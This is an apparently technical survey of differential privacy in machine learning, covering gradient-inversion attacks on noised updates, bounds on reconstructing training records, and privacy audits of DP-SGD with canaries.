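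In theory, an attacker who averaged perfectly would do equally well whether the gradient was concentrated in one neuron or spread over many. In practice, when it is concentrated, the attacker doesn't have to work out which copies belong together and can more easily divide by the bias gradient, which is also noisy. A CIFAR-10 image with pixel values of around one half has a length of about 30, so its bias gradient is about a thirtieth as long as its weight gradient. If 70 neurons share a gradient of length C, each bias gradient is about 0.004C, less than half of the 0.01C of noise on it. Dividing by such a noisy number can turn an image negative or greatly magnify its noise, and a few bad copies can ruin a plain average.

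Bouros and Liavas reduce this problem by weighting each neuron's result by the square of its bias gradient when they estimate which mixtures of inputs are possible. Neurons with bias gradients near zero then have almost no influence.

### Later attacks on a single noised gradient

*Local Differential Privacy is Not Enough* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on users who clip their gradients and add all the noise themselves. The attacking server sees only one update from the victim but can add layers to the model. These layers are meant to direct each image's gradient to a single neuron instead of spreading it over many copies, which clipping would weaken. The model also removes the background of each image, which shortens the gradient further.

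For batches of 16 ImageNet photographs, the reconstructions reached 28.5 decibels, measured against the images without their backgrounds. Random guesses and the older trap weights both scored 8.2 decibels. Without its final denoising steps, the attack still reached 21.8 decibels.

You et al. added very little noise. They set ε = 10 and C = 10 and used a formula from earlier federated learning papers, which gives a standard deviation of 2C/(1,000ε) = 0.002. Relative to C, this is σ = 0.0002, so a gradient of norm C is 5,000 times the standard deviation of the noise. The formula assumes that the user averages clipped gradients over 1,000 records, but the attacked update came from only 16, and the user clipped their combined gradient instead of each record's. Even with 1,000 records, the formula would give μ = 10, which means an ε of about 72 at the paper's δ of 0.01. The attack shows that this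 way of setting the noise is unsafe, but it doesn't show that an update with a real local guarantee of ε = 10 can be inverted.

The shared-clipping limit probably also explains why the older attacks failed here. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values. If 16 neurons each hold one image and share the clipped gradient equally, the signal in a typical pixel is about three times the noise. If the gradient is spread over 1,024 neurons, the signal in each copy is 0.4 times the noise, and an attack that doesn't average the copies recovers mostly noise.

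You et al. do average one quantity, the bias gradient. Their model repeats it 500 times for each image, and the server takes the mean before dividing, which reduces the noise in the divisor by a factor of about 22. For a large image, the bias gradient is much shorter than the weight gradient, so the 500 copies lengthen the whole gradient by only about 1 per cent. The total signal-to-noise ratio still cannot exceed 1/σ, but the server has shifted a little of it to the divisor, where accuracy matters most.

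Their other tests agree with the one-round analysis. Smaller values of ε, which mean more noise, gave worse images. Raising the clipping norm didn't improve them, since the noise grew in proportion.

Other recent attacks use knowledge about images instead of extra copies. *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) guides a diffusion model towards a realistic image that matches the observed gradient. At a noise standard deviation of 0.1 (variance 0.01), the attack reconstructed images better than the earlier methods tested, but more noise made the reconstructions slower and less accurate. Converting this standard deviation to σ requires a known clipping norm C. With C = 1, σ would be 0.1 and μ would be 10, while with C = 10, μ would be 100.

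The same applies to the experiments of Liu and colleagues, who added noise without clipping. When the noise increased from 0.001 to 0.1, the lowest reconstruction error among four attacks on batches of four images rose from 0.19 to 0.22, while the final training loss rose from 0.53 to 1.76. In this test, the noise did much more damage to the model than to the best attack. *MAUI* also reports that the noise needed for small privacy budgets makes the gradients too inaccurate for useful training.

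Noise disrupts an attack much more easily when the attack needs exact values. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) recovered 100 of 128 texts word for word from the updates of a small language model. With every level of Gaussian noise tested, it recovered no texts word for word, though an attacker might still have recovered part of a text. Clipping without noise left all 100 recoverable. You et al. explain that clipping alone does not protect against an attack that divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient, because clipping scales both by the same factor, which cancels.

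## How many rounds does it take to reconstruct a training record?

Recovering an unknown record from noisy gradients takes far more rounds than testing whether a known record was used in training. The test answers one yes-or-no question, while recovery requires estimating every number in the record, which for an image can mean thousands of pixel values, from the same gradients.

Testing for a known record means measuring along one known direction, where T rounds of full participation give a signal-to-noise ratio of √T/σ. An attacker who doesn't know the record doesn't know the direction either and has to estimate every coordinate. Take the simple model that Ziller and colleagues studied, in which the gradient is the record itself. If the record has d values of similar size, each is about C/√d after clipping. Averaging T rounds leaves noise of σC/√T in each coordinate, so the ratio for a single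 value is

√(T/d)/σ.

The signal-to-noise ratio for a typical pixel value reaches 1 after σ²d rounds. A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 values, so at σ = 10 an attacker needs about 307,000 rounds to reach that ratio, compared with 100 rounds when testing whether a known image is present.

For these runs ρ = T/(2σ²). Detection becomes easy when ρ is around 1. If a record is equally likely to be in or out of the training set, the best attacker guesses correctly 76 per cent of the time at ρ = 1 and 93 per cent at ρ = 4.5. In the pixel calculation, recovery happens near ρ = d/2, which is 1,536 for CIFAR-10. But that calculation covers only one model and one simple attack, and a guarantee must also cover cleverer attacks and models that store records in other ways.

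### Reconstruction robustness

*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) studies an attacker who has the finished model and knows every training record except one. The attacker trains thousands of models, each with a different image in place of the missing record, and then trains another network to recover that image from the model's weights. On CIFAR-10 without privacy noise, the reconstructions had an average squared pixel error of 0.0049, compared with 0.0291 for the closest image the attacker already had. With privacy noise on MNIST, the attack failed even at values of ε much too large to prevent membership inference.

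That failure might only have meant that the attack was weak, so they also looked for a proof. They call a training algorithm (η, γ)-reconstruction robust if no attacker can bring the reconstruction error down to η with probability above γ. The answer depends on what the attacker knew beforehand. Let κ be the best chance of success without seeing the model. Then, as long as ρ is below ln(1/κ),

γ = exp(−(√ln(1/κ) − √ρ)²).

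If the attacker knows only that a record lies in a d-dimensional ball, the chance κ of guessing a point within half the ball's radius of the record is at most 2^(−d). So ln(1/κ) is about 0.69d, and a ρ far below d hardly improves the attacker's chances.

Some secrets are much easier to guess. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) gives the example of a photograph of a car, where the attacker wants only four digits on the number plate. Those digits have 10,000 possible values, so κ is 1/10,000 and ln(1/κ) is only 9.2.

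They also found a tighter bound, which uses the whole trade-off between false and correct alarms in place of ρ. If an attacker's blind guess succeeds with probability κ, a guess made after seeing the transcript succeeds with probability at most the correct-alarm rate of the best membership test with false-alarm rate κ. With full participation, this bound is Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + √T/σ). The table applies both bounds to the number plate at σ = 10.

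| Rounds | Chance of success, 2022 bound | Chance of success, 2023 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.44% | 0.33% |
| 500 | 12% | 6.9% |
| 1,000 | 53% | 29% |
| 2,000 | no limit | 77% |

The older bound stops limiting reconstruction at T = 2σ² ln(1/κ), or about 1,840 rounds. This number grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate records, so a short list of candidates offers little protection.

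Hayes and colleagues tested their bound with an attacker who has a list of candidates and sees every noisy gradient. The attacker applies the averaging test for a known record to each candidate and picks the one with the highest total. With ten candidates and full batches, the attacker's success rate almost matched the bound. The bound stayed fairly tight for lists of up to 1,024 candidates as long as ε was below 10.

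They then asked whether runs with equal ε carry equal reconstruction risk, and they don't. With ten candidates, 100 rounds and σ adjusted to give ε = 4 at δ = 10⁻⁵ each time, the results at the two ends of the range were:

| Sampling rate q | Upper bound on success | Success of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 20% | about 15% |
| 0.99 | about 35% | about 32% |

Blind guessing succeeds 10 per cent of the time. At q = 0.01, the record is in none of the batches in 37 per cent of runs, and then the attacker can only guess. The trainer can reach the same ε with less noise, so the few rounds that use the record reveal more. At such a small δ, ε mostly reflects these rare revealing outcomes, while the success rate averages over all outcomes. Raising T at a fixed ε generally raised the bound too.

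### The transition at ρ ≈ d

Neither paper settled whether reconstruction becomes possible once ρ is well above d. In *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*, Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026) prove a limit on every attack and give an attack that reaches the same scale.

They measure the expected squared error of the reconstruction, divided by the record's expected squared length. A perfect copy scores 0, and an attacker who answers with all zeros scores 1. For any training algorithm with a guarantee of ρ,

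relative error ≥ (1/(2πe)) · exp((2/d)(h − ρ)).

Here h is the record's differential entropy, −∫ p ln p, which measures how spread out the possible records are. It is calculated in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits) after the record is scaled so that its values have a mean square of 1. For d independent Gaussian values, h is about 1.42d, and the bound simplifies to exp(−2ρ/d). If ρ is far below d, the error stays close to 1 whatever the attacker does.

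The first of the proof's two steps limits how much information the output contains about the unknown record. A guarantee of ρ keeps the average privacy loss between neighbouring datasets to at most ρ, so the output and the unknown record share at most ρ nats of mutual information. The attacker computes the reconstruction from the output and from records that are independent of the unknown one, so the reconstruction can't contain more information about the unknown record than the output does.

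The second step uses rate-distortion theory, which gives the minimum information needed to make a copy of a given accuracy. If the total squared error is D, the remaining uncertainty about the record is at most (d/2) ln(2πeD/d), the entropy of Gaussian noise of the same size. The reconstruction must therefore supply at least h minus this amount. It can supply at most ρ, which puts a lower bound on D.

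For a Gaussian record, the first halving of the squared error requires half a bit per value, or 1,536 bits (1,065 nats) for an image with 3,072 values. One full-participation round at σ = 10 provides at most 0.005 nats, so even this very rough reconstruction takes at least 213,000 rounds.

The matching attack is on linear regression with output perturbation, in which the trainer solves the problem exactly and adds Gaussian noise once, to the finished weights. At the exact solution, the gradients of all the records and of the regularisation term (a penalty on large weights) add up to zero. An attacker who knows the other records can therefore estimate the target's gradient from the rest of the sum, and in linear regression that gradient is a multiple of the target record. The noise in the weights makes the estimate inexact, but Cairney-Leeming and colleagues show that the relative error is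 at most a constant times d/ρ, provided that there are enough records and the penalty is strong enough. The attack does not determine the record's sign or scale, so the attacker may have to choose between an image and its negative.

In their ImageNet experiment, the model learned to tell elephants from pandas using 2,160 photographs, shrunk to sizes between 12 and 12,288 values. Larger images needed a larger ρ, but the curves of error against ρ/d coincided for all sizes. This held even when each photograph had more values than there were training records, a case the proof doesn't cover. Each point averages only six attacks, so the experiment is better evidence for the scale of the transition than for its exact position.

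### Effective dimension

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so a photograph has much less freedom than d independent numbers. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues model this by assuming that all records lie in an s-dimensional subspace that the attacker knows. Both results then hold with s in place of d, and the transition moves to ρ ≈ s. The attacker ignores noise outside the subspace, just as an attacker testing for a known record ignores noise outside one direction.

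For CIFAR-10 pictures of frogs and trucks, the attacker estimated the subspace from the other training images, keeping the s directions in which they varied most. For s between 10 and 1,000, the error curves were far apart when plotted against ρ but lined up when plotted against ρ/s. At s = 10, however, the error levelled off no matter how large ρ became, because ten directions miss much of an image. A small s therefore gives the attacker a coarse picture in fewer rounds, but recovering the details takes a larger s and more rounds.

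### From ρ to rounds

Cairney-Leeming and colleagues use the replace-one convention, under which T full-participation rounds have ρ = 2T/σ². The smaller add-or-remove value, ρ = T/(2σ²), is enough to bound reconstruction. In *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, Bourne and Allison (2026) show this by comparing each run with one that lacks the record, which also bounds the mutual information.

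Putting ρ = T/(2σ²) into the theorem gives a relative error of at least

exp(−T/(σ²d))

for a Gaussian record. The threshold ρ = d corresponds to T = 2σ²d. With σ = 10, that is about 614,000 full-participation rounds for d = 3,072, and about 2,000 for an effective dimension of 10. These round counts are a calculation from the theorem, not a result that anyone has measured.

The next table is for a Gaussian record with 3,072 values at σ = 10. The last column is for the simple model whose gradient is the record itself. For that model, the best estimate from the averaged gradients has a relative error of about 1/(1 + T/(σ²d)).

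| Rounds | ρ | Relative error, at least | Relative error from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 61,000 | 307 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 307,000 | 1,536 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 614,000 | 3,072 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 3.1 million | 15,360 | 0.00005 | 0.09 |

After 10,000 rounds, an attacker can test for a known image almost without error, but no attacker can reduce the squared error in reconstructing an unknown image by more than about 3 per cent. "Sharp" refers to how closely the two results agree on the scale. The table shows that the error itself falls gradually, and the averaging attacker still has a third of it left at the threshold.

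Cairney-Leeming and colleagues prove their attack only for output perturbation and leave private gradient descent to future work. For DP-SGD on ordinary networks, the theorem therefore gives a number of rounds below which reconstruction must fail, but doesn't show that reconstruction succeeds above that number. An experiment by Hayes and colleagues suggests that the number needed for success is on a similar scale. Their attacker, which had no list of candidates, took the noisy gradients from 100 full-batch rounds, subtracted the gradients of the known records, and searched for the image that best matched the remainders across all rounds.

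The reconstructions became good somewhere between ε = 100 and 1,000 on MNIST, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. For Gaussian rounds at δ = 10⁻⁵, this means ρ was between about 55 and 830 on MNIST, and between about 830 and 9,400 on CIFAR-10. The number of values in each image, d, is 784 for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10, so d falls inside the range of ρ for both datasets. It falls near the top of the MNIST range, perhaps because handwritten digits have large blank areas and so a lower effective dimension.

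### What a whole run can leak

The theorem needs the entropy of the records, which nobody knows for real photographs, and the round counts so far assume full participation. Bourne and Allison deal with both problems. They bound the information that the whole DP-SGD transcript contains about one record by a sum over rounds. Each round contributes its mean privacy loss when the record is in the dataset, which is the average of

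ln(1 − q + q · e^((z − 1/2)/σ²))

over measurements z from a run that includes the record. With q = 1 this is 1/(2σ²), and the sum is ρ again. With q = 0.01 and σ = 1, it is about 0.00008 nats per round instead of 0.5, so a total of 3,072 nats would take over 35 million rounds.

This sum measures the average leak, which is much smaller than ε suggests because most of a moderate ε allows for unusually revealing runs. Bourne and Allison calculated the average leak for a typical training schedule on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs, with 4,400 rounds and q = 0.023. The error ratio in the table is the smallest root-mean-square pixel error that any attacker can achieve, divided by the error from guessing the average face, which is the best guess without the model.

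| ε | Leak, at most (bits) | Error ratio, at least | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.888 | 92.3% |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.805 | 95.4% |
| 8 | 1.8 | 0.696 | 95.7% |
| 16 | 5.1 | 0.513 | 96.1% |
| 32 | 13.3 | 0.131 | 96.7% |
| 64 | 33.2 | 0 | 96.3% |

Without privacy, the model's accuracy was 97.1 per cent. Training at ε = 16, which most guides would call weak privacy, lowered accuracy by one percentage point, and an attacker still couldn't get the average error much below half that of a blind guess. At ε = 8, the attacker's average error was between 0.68 and 0.75 times that of a blind guess on all four image datasets tested. The loss of accuracy varied much more between datasets. On CIFAR-10, the model reached 65.5 per cent at ε = 8, compared with 90.5 per cent without privacy.

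The zero in the last row comes from how Bourne and Allison estimate entropy, and doesn't mean that an attacker can reconstruct faces at ε = 64. They use a sample of 44,000 real images and a method that is very unlikely to overestimate the entropy. But a sample of n images can't rule out that no others exist, in which case log₂ n bits would be enough to identify the right one. For 44,000 faces this is about 15 bits, and the guarantee disappears once the leak exceeds that. If faces had anything like 12,288 independent values, the number of pixel values in each picture, a leak of 33 bits would barely reduce the reconstruction error.

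The estimate is also weaker because it splits the image into small blocks and assumes that the whole leak could go to each one. Bourne and Allison found that this assumption lowers the guaranteed error ratio by 0.10 to 0.33, which is nearly all of the gap between their bound and what an attacker could achieve with the same number of well-chosen bits.

They ran a reconstruction attack to see how much the bound leaves to spare. It used the simple model whose gradient is the record and compared one full-batch release with 100 rounds at q = 0.02, with the noise set so that both leaked the same amount. Any number of full-batch rounds with a fixed gradient is equivalent to one with less noise, so the comparison isolates the effect of random sampling. These are the error ratios for faces:

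| Leak (bits) | Bound | One full-batch release | 100 sampled rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 0.789 | 0.920 | 0.970 |
| 2.89 | 0.628 | 0.884 | 0.941 |
| 8.01 | 0.373 | 0.768 | 0.840 |
| 72.13 | 0 | 0.707 | 0.725 |

At equal leakage, the sampled rounds were harder to exploit, because the attacker had to work out which of them used the target. The ratio hardly falls in the last row because the attack outputs a weighted average of 44,000 other faces, and no such average comes very close to a new face. A better attack might produce a closer reconstruction from the same 72 bits.

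### Secrets that take fewer rounds

A reconstruction can leak serious information even when its pixel error is large. The number plate occupies a small part of the photograph, and an attacker can learn it after a couple of thousand rounds at σ = 10 while the rest of the picture is still noise. A yes-or-no diagnosis is even easier to learn. If the two possible answers give opposite gradients of length C, the attacker reaches a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 after 25 rounds, a quarter of the number needed to infer membership. Bourne and Allison allow for this partly by letting the analyst choose which features of a record the error should measure. For example, they use LPIPS, which compares images using features extracted by a neural network and matches human judgement better than pixel error does. On that measure, the ratio for faces at ε = 16 was 0.588.

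Both 2026 results are also averages over records. In Bourne and Allison's experiments, when the leak was at most 0.72 bits, between 9 and 40 per cent of individual targets had errors below the bound, and the theorem permits this. An unusually simple image, or one close to the average, can be easy to guess even when most images are not.

Copies of a record in the training data also reduce the number of rounds the attack needs. If the same photograph appears 20 times and every round uses all 20 copies, the signal is 20 times larger and ρ is 400 times larger, so the threshold for a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 10 falls from 614,000 rounds to about 1,500. If an attacker knows the other records and they include a copy of the target, the attacker may need no training rounds at all. The theorems exclude this case by assuming that the target is independent of the rest of the data.

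Most real attackers don't know all the other records, which makes reconstruction much harder. When Hayes and colleagues stopped their attacker from subtracting the other records' gradients, the attack became somewhat weaker with four other records in the batch and did no better than guessing with 128.

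## Do attackers who see every round gain as much as the theory allows?

A privacy accountant computes an upper limit on ε, but a real attacker might learn much less than that limit allows. Researchers measure this with a privacy audit, in which they attack a training program and turn their success rate into a lower limit on ε. If the two limits are close, the theory describes a leak that an attacker can exploit. If the lower limit is above the upper one, there is a mistake in the program or the proof.

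When an auditor plants a worst-case record and the attacker sees every round, the measured lower bound on ε nearly matches the theoretical upper bound. For ordinary records, the measured ε is usually much lower.

### From guesses to a lower limit

The auditor plants a record, called a canary, and trains the model many times with it and many times without it. After each run, an attacker guesses whether the canary was there. Under an (ε, δ) guarantee, the rate of correct alarms is at most e^ε times the rate of false alarms, plus δ. The measured rates therefore imply

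ε ≥ ln((correct-alarm rate − δ) / false-alarm rate).

The auditor can only estimate the rates roughly from a limited number of runs, so they use the lowest correct-alarm rate and the highest false-alarm rate that are plausible given the results. At 95 per cent confidence, the resulting lower bound on ε exceeds the true value in at most 5 per cent of audits.

Allowing for statistical uncertainty can greatly reduce the ε that an audit establishes. In *Adversary Instantiation* (2021), Nasr, Song and colleagues audited CIFAR-10 models trained with ε = 4, using an ordinary image as the canary and an attacker who saw only the finished model's outputs. The correct-alarm rate was 1.7 per cent and the false-alarm rate 0.2 per cent, which would give ε ≥ 2.1 if both rates were exact. But 0.2 per cent of 1,000 runs is two false alarms, and allowing for the uncertainty reduced the lower bound to 0.31.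 With 1,000 runs, even an attacker who was right every time could have shown only that ε was at least 5.6. A low result can therefore reflect a weak attack or too few runs rather than little leakage.

### Scoring a transcript

An attacker with the transcript scores each round by measuring the noisy gradient along the canary's gradient, as in the test for a known record. The attacker then adds the scores or multiplies their likelihoods. These audits don't subtract the other records' gradients first, so they work best when those gradients are perpendicular to the canary's.

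In 2021, Nasr and colleagues tested six attackers of increasing strength on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Purchase, a dataset of shopping records. The strongest chose the whole dataset and inserted a gradient directly, without a record to produce it. It gave the records the labels that the untrained model already predicted, so their gradients were close to zero. The learning rate was also zero, so the noise from one round did not affect the next round's gradients. The model learned nothing, but the privacy guarantee still applied, because it has to hold for any learning rate and covers the noisy gradients even if the trainer never uses them.

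After a million repetitions, this attack gave a lower limit of 3.6 on the privacy loss, where the theory allows up to 4. The attack is close to the simplest form of averaging, since the model is frozen and the same planted gradient is added each round with fresh noise. With an ordinary dataset and 1,000 runs, planting a gradient gave a lower limit of only 0.3, where the theory allows up to 1.

### Measuring μ instead of ε

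Much of that remaining gap was statistical. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, used the fact that the noise is Gaussian to estimate μ first and convert it to ε afterwards. If α is the false-alarm rate and β the rate of missed detections, then

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β).

Suppose both error rates are 31 per cent. The formula gives μ = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which means ε = 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The direct formula gives only ε = ln(0.69/0.31) = 0.8 from the same error rates. To reach 4.4 directly, an auditor has to set a threshold so strict that false alarms almost never happen, and then observe enough of them to estimate their rate. In one comparison, the direct method needed about 100 million observations to approach the theoretical value, while estimating μ needed only 1,000.

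Each round also gives the auditor two scores, one for a noisy gradient computed with the canary and one for a noisy gradient computed without it. A run of 2,500 rounds therefore gives 5,000 scores and takes about as much computation as training two models. The table shows the lower limits for planted gradients, including those from a test on images with random pixels and labels.

| Theoretical ε | CIFAR-10 | Purchase | Random images |
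|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 3.73 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| 8 | 7.09 | 6.94 | 7.12 |
| 16 | 13.95 | 13.80 | 15.14 |

These limits use a Bayesian method to account for uncertainty. A more conservative method lowered the limit for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 from 7.09 to 5.80. The choice of dataset made little difference, so a planted gradient can leak nearly as much as the theory allows even without an artificial dataset.

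However, this audit only estimates the loss of a single round, using all the scores together, and then calculates the total with the composition rules. The results confirm that a round can leak about as much as its guarantee permits, but they don't show how the loss grows over rounds, because the growth in the table comes from the theorem.

The method is also good at finding programming errors. In a program with a claimed ε of 1.27 that clipped gradients only after averaging them, the audit showed that ε was above 35. It also detected noise that was slightly too small, in a case where the true ε was 1.57. But an audit can only detect errors in the steps it runs. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier audits, including this one, left out the division by batch size and so could not detect the leak this division causes.

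### Why planted gradients leak more than ordinary records

The planted gradient in these audits equals C in one coordinate and zero in all others, so it has the maximum length in every round. It is also nearly perpendicular to the real gradients, which spread over many coordinates. An ordinary record's gradient usually has neither property, because it overlaps with the gradients of similar records and shrinks as the model learns the record.

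Nasr and colleagues also tested planted images, where the attacker chooses the image but the model determines its gradient. They adjusted each image to make its gradient as close as possible to perpendicular to the average gradient of typical records. For a Wide ResNet, the lower limits nearly matched the theory up to about ε = 10. For a simpler network trained on the same CIFAR-10 images, they were much lower.

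Even the high values should be read with some caution, because they come from only the first 250 of 2,500 rounds. The estimate from the whole run was lower, so the later rounds leaked less than the early ones. The near match depends on extrapolating from the most revealing part of training. With random images and labels, the early rounds were not more revealing. Nasr and colleagues leave the cause open, but shrinking gradients would fit both results, since gradients would shrink as the model learned a general pattern, and random labels have no such pattern.

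Attacks using other crafted records also gained less than the theory allows. *CANIFE* (2022) describes an audit for federated learning that regularly freezes the model, designs a new crafted record (a canary) and tries 100 times to detect it. For a text model trained with ε = 50, the measured privacy loss remained well below the theoretical one.

### Audits that need only one run

Training even two copies of a large model can be too expensive. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) flip a coin for each of many canaries to decide whether to include it in a single training run. The attacker then guesses each coin flip. If δ is negligible, an ε guarantee limits the chance of a correct guess to e^ε/(1 + e^ε), so too many correct guesses show that ε must be larger. The proof shows that one run with many independent canaries is almost as informative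 as many runs with one canary each.

The limit on correct guesses is loose for Gaussian noise because it holds for any algorithm. At ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best attacker against a Gaussian guarantee is right about 68 per cent of the time. An auditor who guessed for every canary could conclude only that ε ≥ ln(0.68/0.32), or about 0.75, however many canaries there were. The auditor can do better by guessing only for the canaries with the most extreme scores, but fewer guesses leave more uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, Steinke and colleagues obtained a lower bound on ε of 1.8, where the theory allows 4.

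More canaries may not close this gap. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) notes that audits with many runs approach the true ε if the auditor picks the right datasets and does enough runs, but one-run audits of some algorithms do not seem to.

Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues (2023), in *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning*, avoided the loose limit by fitting Gaussian curves to the scores. They planted 1,000 artificial users who sent random updates while a word-prediction model trained for 2,048 rounds. Random directions in a model with 4.1 million parameters are almost perpendicular, so the auditor doesn't need to know the real users' updates. They kept only each artificial user's highest score across all rounds. They estimated ε at 382, 89 and 2.7 where the theory gave 300, 100 and 30.

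The first estimate exceeds the theoretical maximum. A valid lower bound would do so only rarely, but Andrew and colleagues stress that their method doesn't give a formal bound. The estimate drops to 2.7 because each user took part in only one round, and the theoretical figure assumes that the attacker knows which one. At that noise level, an update raises the score by about 4.3 standard deviations, but the highest of 2,048 scores made of pure noise is already about 3.4 standard deviations. Keeping only the highest score also discards evidence if a user takes part repeatedly. In a test on handwritten characters with five passes through the data, the estimate was 17.9, while the theoretical figure was 33.8.

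Three 2025 papers improved one-run audits. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* treats each coin flip as a bit sent through a noisy channel and works out when a single run can be enough. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* models the attacker's full trade-off between errors and reports lower bounds on privacy loss close to what the theory allows. The method in *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* checks the scores as training proceeds and can stop before the run ends, but measures only the privacy loss per round.

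### Adding up the rounds in an actual run

In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) used 5,000 canaries in a CIFAR-10 run of 2,500 rounds and added up each canary's scores over the whole run. They fitted one Gaussian to the totals of the included canaries and another to the totals of the rest. In their model of the scores, the two means differ by q√T/σ standard deviations of the noise, the same ratio as for an attacker who averages without knowing which rounds used the record.

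With q = 0.082 and σ = 2.62, this ratio is 1.56, which corresponds to ε of about 7.5. The theoretical ε is higher, at 8, because the best attacker would give extra weight to unusually high scores. The audit's lower limit was 6.65. Most of the difference from 7.5 is probably the allowance for estimating the two curves from a limited number of canaries.

They then introduced errors into the program, whose stated privacy guarantee was still ε = 8. The table compares their results with those from Steinke and colleagues' method and a 2025 method by Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri.

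| Program | True ε | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Twice as many rounds, same noise | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Twice the sampling rate | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |
| Half the required noise | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |

The second row tests whether the privacy loss grows with the number of rounds. Doubling the rounds should multiply μ by √2, or 1.41. The lower limits of 6.7 and 9.8 convert to μ values of about 1.43 and 1.97, a ratio of 1.37. An attacker with the transcript gained almost exactly as much from the extra rounds as the theory predicts, at least for planted gradients.

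The stronger result depends on the scores being Gaussian. Agrawal and colleagues estimate that the error from this assumption is far below δ, and the real scores matched simulations containing only the noise and the canary's own gradient. The other two methods in the table don't need the assumption, which is partly why their limits are lower.

### Is the guarantee too pessimistic?

For ordinary records, the actual leakage often seems to be smaller than the theory allows. The attack on the CIFAR-10 image gave a lower limit of 0.31 for ε, while the guarantee was ε = 4, and the same attack did little better than chance on MNIST. These results have encouraged some researchers to train with an ε so large that it provides almost no formal guarantee, in the hope that the actual leakage will be small. Many attackers also see only the final model, which gives them less information.

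But a lower limit can't show that a record is safe, because a stronger attack might extract more. The 0.31 came from an attacker who didn't have the transcript, and from too few runs to measure rare false alarms well. The guarantee also has to protect everyone in the dataset, including people whose records are unusual. Nasr and colleagues give the example of someone from a group with few records in the training data. Like a mislabelled image, such a record can have a long gradient throughout training.

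Proving a smaller ε for realistic cases would therefore require assuming a less capable attacker. In 2021, Nasr and colleagues found that switching from an artificial dataset to a real one weakened the attack only slightly, while letting the attacker plant only records, not gradients, weakened it much more. They suggest that assuming every gradient comes from an actual record is more likely to yield a better guarantee than assuming the dataset is natural.

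## Does the loss keep growing if only the final model is released?

The composition rules add up the privacy loss from every round as though the trainer had published every noisy gradient. Many trainers publish only the finished model, which is known as the hidden-state setting. In this setting, the total privacy loss stops growing for some convex loss functions. Neural networks have non-convex loss functions, for which the proven upper limits on privacy loss are too large to be useful. Researchers have also constructed loss functions for which hiding the earlier rounds gives no extra privacy.

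Withholding the intermediate models does not by itself remove much information. With plain gradient steps, the final model differs from the starting model by the sum of all the noisy gradients times a known factor, so an attacker who knows the starting model can work out that sum. If the loss is linear, each record has the same gradient wherever the model is. If the target also participates in every round, the sum contains all the evidence about the target that the transcript does, as with averaging, and the final model has the same μ = √T/σ as the transcript.

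With random batches, withholding the transcript helps a little even for a linear loss, because the attacker can use only the plain average of the noisy gradients. For q = 0.01, σ = 1 and 10,000 rounds, this lowers μ from 1.31 to 1.0 and ε from about 6.0 to 4.4. But μ is still q√T/σ, which grows without limit as T increases.

### How later rounds can hide earlier ones

A loss function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, so it can't have separate valleys. It is M-smooth if moving the model's parameters by some distance changes the gradient by at most M times that distance.

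Two training runs that differ only in whether they include the target can reach different models. If the loss is convex and M-smooth and the learning rate η is at most 2/M, a gradient step on the same batch cannot widen the gap between these models, however many parameters they have. With one parameter, the step multiplies the gap by 1 − ηf″, where f″ is the average curvature of the loss between the two models. Since f″ lies between 0 and M, this factor lies between −1 and 1.

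Meanwhile, each round adds fresh noise. In 2018, Feldman, Mironov and colleagues used this to prove what they called privacy amplification by iteration. Suppose the target participates only in the first of T rounds and shifts the sum by C. Divide this shift into T equal parts and let the noise of each round hide one part. Hiding a shift of C/T behind noise of σC costs μ = 1/(σT), and the squares add up over the rounds, so the total is

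μ = 1/(σ√T).

With σ = 1, the record's μ falls from 1 after its own round to 0.1 after 100 rounds, and ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ falls from 4.4 to 0.34. The proof needs convexity so that the part of the gap the noise has not yet hidden does not grow as training continues.

Each time a record participates, it adds to the gap. The total levels off only if earlier differences shrink, as they do when the loss is strongly convex, meaning its curvature is at least some λ > 0. For a small enough learning rate η, each step then multiplies the existing gap by at most c = 1 − ηλ.

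A quadratic loss with one parameter shows the effect exactly, if the target contributes C in every round and clipping leaves the other gradients unchanged. After many rounds, the target's contributions add up to C(1 + c + c² + …) = C/(1 − c). The noise shrinks in the same way, and its variance adds up to σ²C²/(1 − c²). The signal-to-noise ratio of the final model therefore levels off at

√((1 + c)/(1 − c)) / σ.

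The table uses c = 0.99 and σ = 10, with ε at δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Rounds | μ, transcript | μ, final model | ε, transcript | ε, final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.96 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
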